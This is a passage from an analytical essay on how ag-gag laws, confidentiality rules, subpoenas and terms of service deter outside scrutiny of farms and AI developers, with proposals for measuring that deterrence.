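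The cameras give veterinarians much of what an undercover investigator collects, without anyone having to lie to get a job. They film every shift, so a veterinarian who sees a worker beat a pig on Tuesday can check what he did on Monday. Unlike a television audience, she can also intervene immediately. The weakness is that the owner installs and runs the cameras, and the workers know where they are.

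There are good reasons not to put all this footage online. Workers have not agreed to appear there, and some might receive threats, as the owner of the Idaho dairy did. Even lawful slaughter upsets viewers, but this is a less convincing reason because it would justify hiding almost anything that happens in the plant.

Secrecy also leaves the veterinarian's judgment unchecked. In the Australian goat slaughterhouse case, the activists and the government veterinarian disagreed about what the footage showed. Under the English camera model, the activists would never have seen the footage and could not have disputed the official reading. Regulators could publish samples with workers' faces blurred, to protect staff while letting outsiders check how strictly officials apply the rules.

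### California's quarantined dairies

California Rural Legal Assistance, a nonprofit that represents farmworkers, asked the state's agriculture department for a list of dairies under quarantine for H5N1 bird flu. The department released records but blacked out the dairies' names and locations, and a court in California had to decide whether the public could see them.

The nonprofit wanted to bring workers protective equipment and tell them about their rights. It believed many dairies were ignoring a state rule meant to stop diseases from spreading from animals to people. The First Amendment Coalition's *California Rural Legal Assistance v. California Department of Food and Agriculture* reports that at least 36 dairy workers had caught the virus, and that the true number may be much higher because workers feared immigration enforcement. The coalition, a free-speech group, joined the lawsuit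 in November 2025. David Cremins, a lawyer for the nonprofit, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the public has a right to check whether officials are doing their jobs.

The Sacramento County Superior Court ruled for the department in 2026, finding that protecting disease reporting and biosecurity outweighed the public's interest in disclosure (AG Information Network of the West, *Judge Upholds Confidentiality of Quarantined California Dairies*, 2026).

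Both reasons have some merit. A farmer who expects to see his dairy's name in the news may wait before reporting a sick cow, and the virus can spread with each day's delay. Reporters and activists who visit a named dairy could carry the virus to the next one. But the state does not depend entirely on farmers' cooperation, because it also takes part in a national program that tests milk for the virus. The California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Update for California Dairy Producers* (2026) shows that the state had lifted all the quarantines by March, which weakens the biosecurity argument for keeping the old list secret. The argument about reporting still applies, because farmers in the next outbreak will remember how farmers were treated in this one.

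Workers at the quarantined dairies had the strongest need to know about the quarantines. The state could have required each dairy to warn them without publishing a list. That would have addressed the health concern better than secrecy did, but outsiders still could not have checked whether the dairies gave the warnings or handed out masks.

California's rule keeping AI incident reports confidential has a similar justification. A developer that expects bad publicity may read "critical safety incident" as narrowly as it can, so confidentiality could lead to fuller reports. But in the dairy case a judge could at least weigh secrecy against the public's interest, while for AI incidents the legislature chose secrecy in advance.

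| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Who may publish | If a finding is unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Nobody, if the tester follows the conditions | The tester, after any agreed delay | The company may not sue or close the account |
| HackerOne's promise | Each company that adopts it | The tester, under the program's disclosure rules | The company may not sue, but may still close the account |
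| Developer's access program | The developer | Depends on the agreement | The developer can decline to invite the tester again |
| DSA Article 40, non-public data | The coordinator at the company's EU base | The researcher, who must publish | The company cannot veto it |
| English slaughterhouse cameras | The law gives official veterinarians access | Officials, within legal limits | Officials can act against the plant |
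| SB 53 incident reports | The law gives the state access | The state, without naming companies | The public may never learn which company it concerns |

### A study of ChatGPT's diet advice

Suppose in early 2027 a researcher at a Dutch university suspects that ChatGPT's search function recommends dangerous diets to teenagers. She can start by asking it questions herself, but OpenAI's terms restrict such testing, so a safe harbor would help. She could also cite the Commission's decision against X to argue that the DSA entitles her to collect publicly accessible data whatever the terms say. OpenAI might reply that an answer generated for one user isn't public in the way a post on X is.

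Her own tests can show that the advice is dangerous, but not how many teenagers have received it. She needs OpenAI's internal figures for that, and a safe harbor does not oblige the company to provide them. She would have to apply under Article 40, probably to the Irish coordinator, which has 80 working days to decide. OpenAI could then ask for changes to the request to protect users' privacy or its trade secrets. If the coordinator upheld the request, she would get the figures and could publish her results even if OpenAI strongly objected to them.

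The Commission could demand the same figures for its own investigation and might get them sooner. It could then make OpenAI change the product before her application was decided. Parents would benefit from the change, but they might never learn how many children had seen the old advice.

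## How much scrutiny these rules deter

A right of access does not help a researcher who has already decided that a study is too risky. Lawyers use the term **chilling effect** for cases where people give up lawful speech or investigation because they fear legal consequences. The effect is hard to measure because it consists of investigations that never happened. Newspapers don't report which farms they decided not to visit, and a group that drops a plan may have done so because it ran out of money or couldn't get its investigator hired.

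The legal definition of a chilling effect also leaves out some of what the public loses. If a valid trespass law keeps an investigator off a farm, a court would see no chilling effect because the law deterred only unlawful conduct, but the public still goes without the footage.

### Suing over an abandoned investigation

To challenge a law in federal court, a person needs **standing**, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. If only ordinary injuries counted, an investigator would have to break the law and risk jail or heavy damages before challenging it. In free-speech cases, courts therefore accept a credible threat of enforcement as the injury, and if several groups with nearly identical positions sue together, only one has to show such a threat, as Colwell explains.

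PETA used this rule in North Carolina. *Appeals court pulls back on N.C. 'ag-gag' law ruling* (Robertson, 2023) reports that PETA had wanted to investigate animal-testing laboratories at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill but gave up the plan for fear of prosecution. The danger under the state's 2015 act was a lawsuit rather than prosecution. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit held that PETA and its fellow plaintiffs had standing. They had carried out undercover investigations before and said that only fear of liability was stopping them.

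The groups eventually won protection for newsgathering, but Judge Floyd declined to strike down the whole act in advance, partly because it had no record of enforcement. A law that nobody has enforced can therefore be harder to strike down entirely, even if people are obeying it out of fear.

Arkansas modeled a law on North Carolina's in 2017. DeAnn Vaught, a state legislator and pig farmer, co-sponsored it. Two years later the Animal Legal Defense Fund, Animal Equality and two other groups sued the Vaughts' farm and Peco Foods, a chicken company. The groups said they had retained an investigator to apply for jobs at both businesses but had not gone ahead because of the law. The trial judge dismissed the case, finding any injury too speculative because neither business had hired the investigator.

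The Eighth Circuit reversed the district judge 2–1 in August 2021. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Vaught* (2021), published by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, Judge Steven Colloton asked whether the groups' fear of being sued was "objectively reasonable". Animal Equality said it had filmed inside hundreds of facilities, so the plan to investigate was realistic. The groups had also asked both businesses in writing to waive their right to sue, and neither had replied. Colloton thought it plausible that owners would use the right to sue that the legislature had given them. Judge Bobby Shepherd dissented because too much still had to happen: someone had to hire the investigator, she had to collect information that the groups then published, and the owner had to sue.

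Colloton's ruling is weak evidence of how much scrutiny the law deterred. Courts take the plaintiffs' statements as true at that stage of a case, so nobody had tested whether the investigation would have gone ahead without the law.

The victory did not last. The Vaughts promised not to sue, and the groups dropped them from the case. Peco Foods made no such promise, but in March 2023 the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed the claim against it, because the First Amendment restrains only government and Peco had not asked a court to enforce the law (*Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Peco Foods, Inc.*, 2023). He read *Cohen v. Cowles Media* as letting people raise the First Amendment as a defense when they are sued, but not sue a private company first.

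In North Carolina, the groups had avoided this problem by suing the attorney general and the university's chancellor. Arkansas exempts state agencies and state-funded universities from its law, so the groups had fewer officials to sue. Peco could keep the threat of a lawsuit in place just by staying silent. To get a ruling, an investigator would have to take the job, film, and wait for a lawsuit that might claim up to $5,000 a day. The groups had also named their targets and described their plan, which gave both businesses reason to check job applicants more carefully.

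An AI tester who drops a study for fear of a contract claim might have standing to sue the developer under the First Amendment. But she would face the same obstacle, because the developer would not have involved the government until it went to court to enforce the contract.

### The known prosecutions

On February 8, 2013, Amy Meyer, a 25-year-old activist, recorded a slaughterhouse in Draper, Utah, with her cellphone. Her video showed a forklift moving a sick cow, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Eleven days later, prosecutors charged her with "agricultural operation interference" under Utah's 2012 ag-gag law, which carried up to six months in jail. Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Ag-gag’ reflex* (2013) called her the first person in the country to face such a charge, but Food Safety News (2013) called her case "possibly" the first under any state's law.

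Prosecutors dropped the charge on April 30, a day after the case made national headlines. The prosecutor told The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) that the publicity had not influenced him. Meyer had produced footage showing she was on public property for at least part of the time. The slaughterhouse, which Draper's mayor partly owned, said trespassers had refused to leave.

Meyer knew about the law and said she had stayed on public land because of it, so the law changed where she stood but did not stop her from filming. Her experience could make others more cautious, since she had to hire a lawyer and go to court even though she had tried to obey the law. It could also encourage them, because she won quickly and later joined the lawsuit that overturned the Utah law.

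Utah charged four more activists after an incident near Circle Four Farms, a large pig operation, in September 2014. Their lawyer said they had been on the roadside. Prosecutors dropped the ag-gag charges at the company's request but kept the trespass charges, according to Food Safety News' *Utah Prosecutor Drops ‘Ag-Gag’ Charges Against Vegan Activists* (2015).

In Iowa, an activist named Matt Johnson secretly recorded Iowa Select Farms using heat to kill pigs in 2020, when the pandemic had closed many slaughterhouses. Foley reported for the Associated Press that prosecutors dropped the first of two cases against him, for trespassing, at the request of Iowa Select, whose employees faced subpoenas to testify. The company said it "cannot be distracted by individuals who choose to break the law and grandstand".

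The second case included a charge under one of Iowa's ag-gag laws. In January 2022 a judge upheld that charge and dismissed the whole case hours later, The Dissenter's *Iowa Judge Upholds Ag-Gag Charge Brought Against Animal Rights Activist* reports. Prosecutors had asked for the dismissal the day before the trial was due to start and did not say why, according to The Gazette's *Second case dropped against man who exposed Iowa hog deaths*.

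In the two Utah cases and Johnson's second case, prosecutors brought ag-gag charges against six people and convicted none of them on those charges. None of the six had taken a farm job under false pretenses, which is the method these laws mainly target. The laws may have frightened people out of trying it, or farms may not have caught those who did. Farms also have a reason to avoid a trial, because their managers can be called to testify and the footage can return to the news.

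A count of ag-gag charges misses other kinds of legal trouble. It would leave out Taylor Radig, whom a Colorado sheriff charged with animal cruelty over footage she had taken, and an investigator who gave up after receiving a lawyer's letter.

### What would separate deterrence from neglect

The number of investigations is a more useful measure of how much scrutiny a law deters than the number of prosecutions. Prosecutions could be rare because the law frightened everyone into obeying it or because officials had forgotten about it.

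| Evidence | If the law deters strongly | If the law has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions | Few, because few people break the law | Few, because officials rarely use it |
| Investigations after the law passes | Fall compared with similar states | Follow the same trend as similar states |
| Investigations after a court strikes it down | Recover | Change little |
| Good tips that groups decline to pursue | More refusals on legal advice | No more refusals than before |

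The Animal Legal Defense Fund claimed in *Court Rules Iowa Ag-Gag Law Unconstitutional* that no undercover investigations had taken place in Iowa since the state passed the law in 2012. The group was a plaintiff in the case and benefited from showing that the law had stopped its work, but it also has inside knowledge because advocacy groups carry out many of these investigations.

Even an accurate count of zero needs a baseline. The law stood for nearly seven years before a trial court struck it down in January 2019. If groups had previously investigated an Iowa farm once every three years on average, chance alone would produce a gap that long about one time in ten. If they had investigated one every year, chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand. (Both figures assume that investigations occur independently and at a steady rate.)

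Researchers have already compared states in this way, but to study investment. Gamble's 2019 thesis, *Do Ag-Gag Laws Affect Farm Business Investment?*, examined the early laws of Kansas, Montana and North Dakota using annual data from 1980 to 2010 and the synthetic control method. This method combines several states without the law into a weighted average that closely follows the earlier trend of the state with the law. A gap that opens after the law passes is an estimate of its effect. Gamble found no effect on the numbers of feeder cattle and hogs, which the thesis used as proxies for investment.

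The same method could work for investigations. But if investigators move to Nebraska because of Iowa's law, comparing the two states will exaggerate the law's effect, because Nebraska's count will rise as Iowa's falls. A researcher would also need the national total to tell whether groups had stopped investigating or had only moved.

Court rulings against these laws offer a second test. Kansas had its law for 31 years before the Tenth Circuit struck it down in 2021, so a rise in investigations there afterward would suggest that the law had deterred them. Iowa is less useful because the legislature replaced its 2012 law within about two months of the ruling against it. The best evidence may be in the groups' files. If a group recorded every credible tip and why it rejected any of them, a researcher could compare how often lawyers' advice decided the matter before and after a law passed.

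### Learning about the laws lowers trust in farmers

Experiments can measure how people react when they learn that these laws exist. In *Awareness of ag-gag laws erodes trust in farmers*, Robbins, Franks and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 716 American adults in an online survey to read either a description of ag-gag laws or a neutral control article about hay. The description covered typical laws and gave arguments for and against them, in varying order, according to Faunalytics' *Ag-Gag Laws And Public Trust*. Both groups then answered the same questions.

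People who had read about the laws trusted farmers 0.88 points less on a scale from 1 to 7, enough to move the average from slight trust to slight distrust. They also rated farm animals' welfare 0.73 points lower and farmers' care for the environment 0.50 points lower. Their support for stricter animal-protection laws was 0.23 points higher. Their views on food safety and workers' rights did not differ significantly. Republicans lost about as much trust as Democrats did.

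Random assignment makes it likely that the reading caused the difference, but which part of it did so is less clear. Arguments against ag-gag laws tend to mention animal abuse, and an article about hay does not, so some readers may have reacted to the reminder of cruelty rather than the attempt at secrecy. A control group that read about abuse but not the laws would help separate the two. The survey also measured opinions right after the reading, and the effect may fade.

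Only 9 percent of the group that read about the laws had already heard of them. An industry may therefore lose little trust by quietly lobbying for such a law and more by enforcing it, since a prosecution like Meyer's attracts reporters. That gives farms another reason to ask prosecutors to drop charges, though the experiment did not test this.

### People who decline to talk

Regulators sometimes see a chilling effect directly, when they ask someone for information and the person refuses. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that some people had declined to cooperate, or had limited their cooperation, because of a confidentiality agreement (*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, 2026). Others talked only after notifying the company, as their agreements required, which let the company prepare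 its answers before investigators arrived.

GAO also interviewed specialists at six organizations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of them said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage reports. Even an unenforceable agreement can deter an employee who doesn't know that a court would reject it. Finding out can mean paying a lawyer, and specialists at two of the organizations said that this cost also deters people.

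Sayidali and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite GAO as finding that sweeping agreements chill reports even when courts would not enforce them. GAO chose the six organizations and four federal agencies for their experience, not as a representative sample, and it did not measure how many reports the agreements deterred or study AI companies. The interviews do show that the problem occurs, and the FTC officials described cases they had encountered themselves.

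Official statistics are a poor measure of how much scrutiny these rules deter. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC brought 11 cases against people and companies for impeding whistleblowers, the most in any year. The rise could mean that companies were silencing more employees or that the SEC was looking harder for violations. Tip counts are no more reliable, because two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips that year.

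AI companies have some unusual ways to make employees cautious. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened equity that people had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues add that employees at private companies can often sell their shares only in sales the company controls, so even those who keep their equity may need to stay on good terms with the company to sell it.

Dismissals can also frighten the employees who remain. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. Her former colleagues probably can't tell who is right, so a cautious one might stay silent even if the company's account is true.

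### Suspended accounts and subpoenas

The suspensions that Longpre and colleagues described in 2024 are no measure of how many people the terms deterred from testing at all. The artist whom Midjourney suspended repeatedly must have returned after the first suspension, so at least one tester was willing to risk another.

Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking a developer's terms can be a fair reason to cut off a researcher, but they worry that a developer could use those terms to remove researchers who find something inconvenient. An outsider could tell the two apart by comparing researchers who broke the same rule. If the developer suspended those who published embarrassing results far more often than those who published favorable ones, its claim that it suspended them for the breach would be hard to believe.

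OpenAI has also used subpoenas, legal demands for documents, against groups that criticized it. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served one on Nathan Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees that supported California's SB 53 and had criticized OpenAI's corporate restructuring. OpenAI issued the subpoena in its litigation with Elon Musk, and Calvin said it demanded all his private communications about SB 53 (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

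Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, also received a subpoena. He said it effectively demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding. He said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors, and that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, so it was reasonable to ask whether he funded the group. Kwon's explanation is less convincing for the requests for messages about a state bill or a list of journalists' names. Johnston said he would happily have answered a simple question about whether Musk funded him.

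The subpoenas did not silence either man. Encode refused to hand over documents, saying that Musk did not fund it, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not responded since. He had waited until the governor signed SB 53 to describe the episode publicly, but he said this was to keep attention on the bill. He also called this time the most stressful period of his professional life. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the company. He noted that he might be risking his career, then wrote that "this doesn't seem great."

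If the subpoenas deterred anyone, it was more likely the people whose names they could have revealed. A former employee who had been talking to the Midas Project might stop after learning that OpenAI wanted the group's list of contacts. Johnston and OpenAI might not notice, but the group's later reports would contain less information.

### How to measure deterrence at AI companies

OpenAI created a natural experiment in May 2024 when it released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it. A researcher could count how often those people criticized the company before and after the release, and do the same for former employees who had never signed. The second group is needed because the controversy over the agreements gave everyone more to say that month. If only those who had signed became more outspoken, the agreements had probably kept them quiet.

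A developer could run an experiment to measure how much its terms deter outside testers. It could invite researchers to propose studies of its model's failures, then promise a randomly chosen half that it would neither sue them nor close their accounts. The other half would work under the ordinary terms. Comparing the share of each group that finished and published would show how much the promise mattered, and the proposals people later abandoned would show which subjects they considered too risky. The result would probably understate the deterrent effect, because the most frightened researchers would not give the developer their names.
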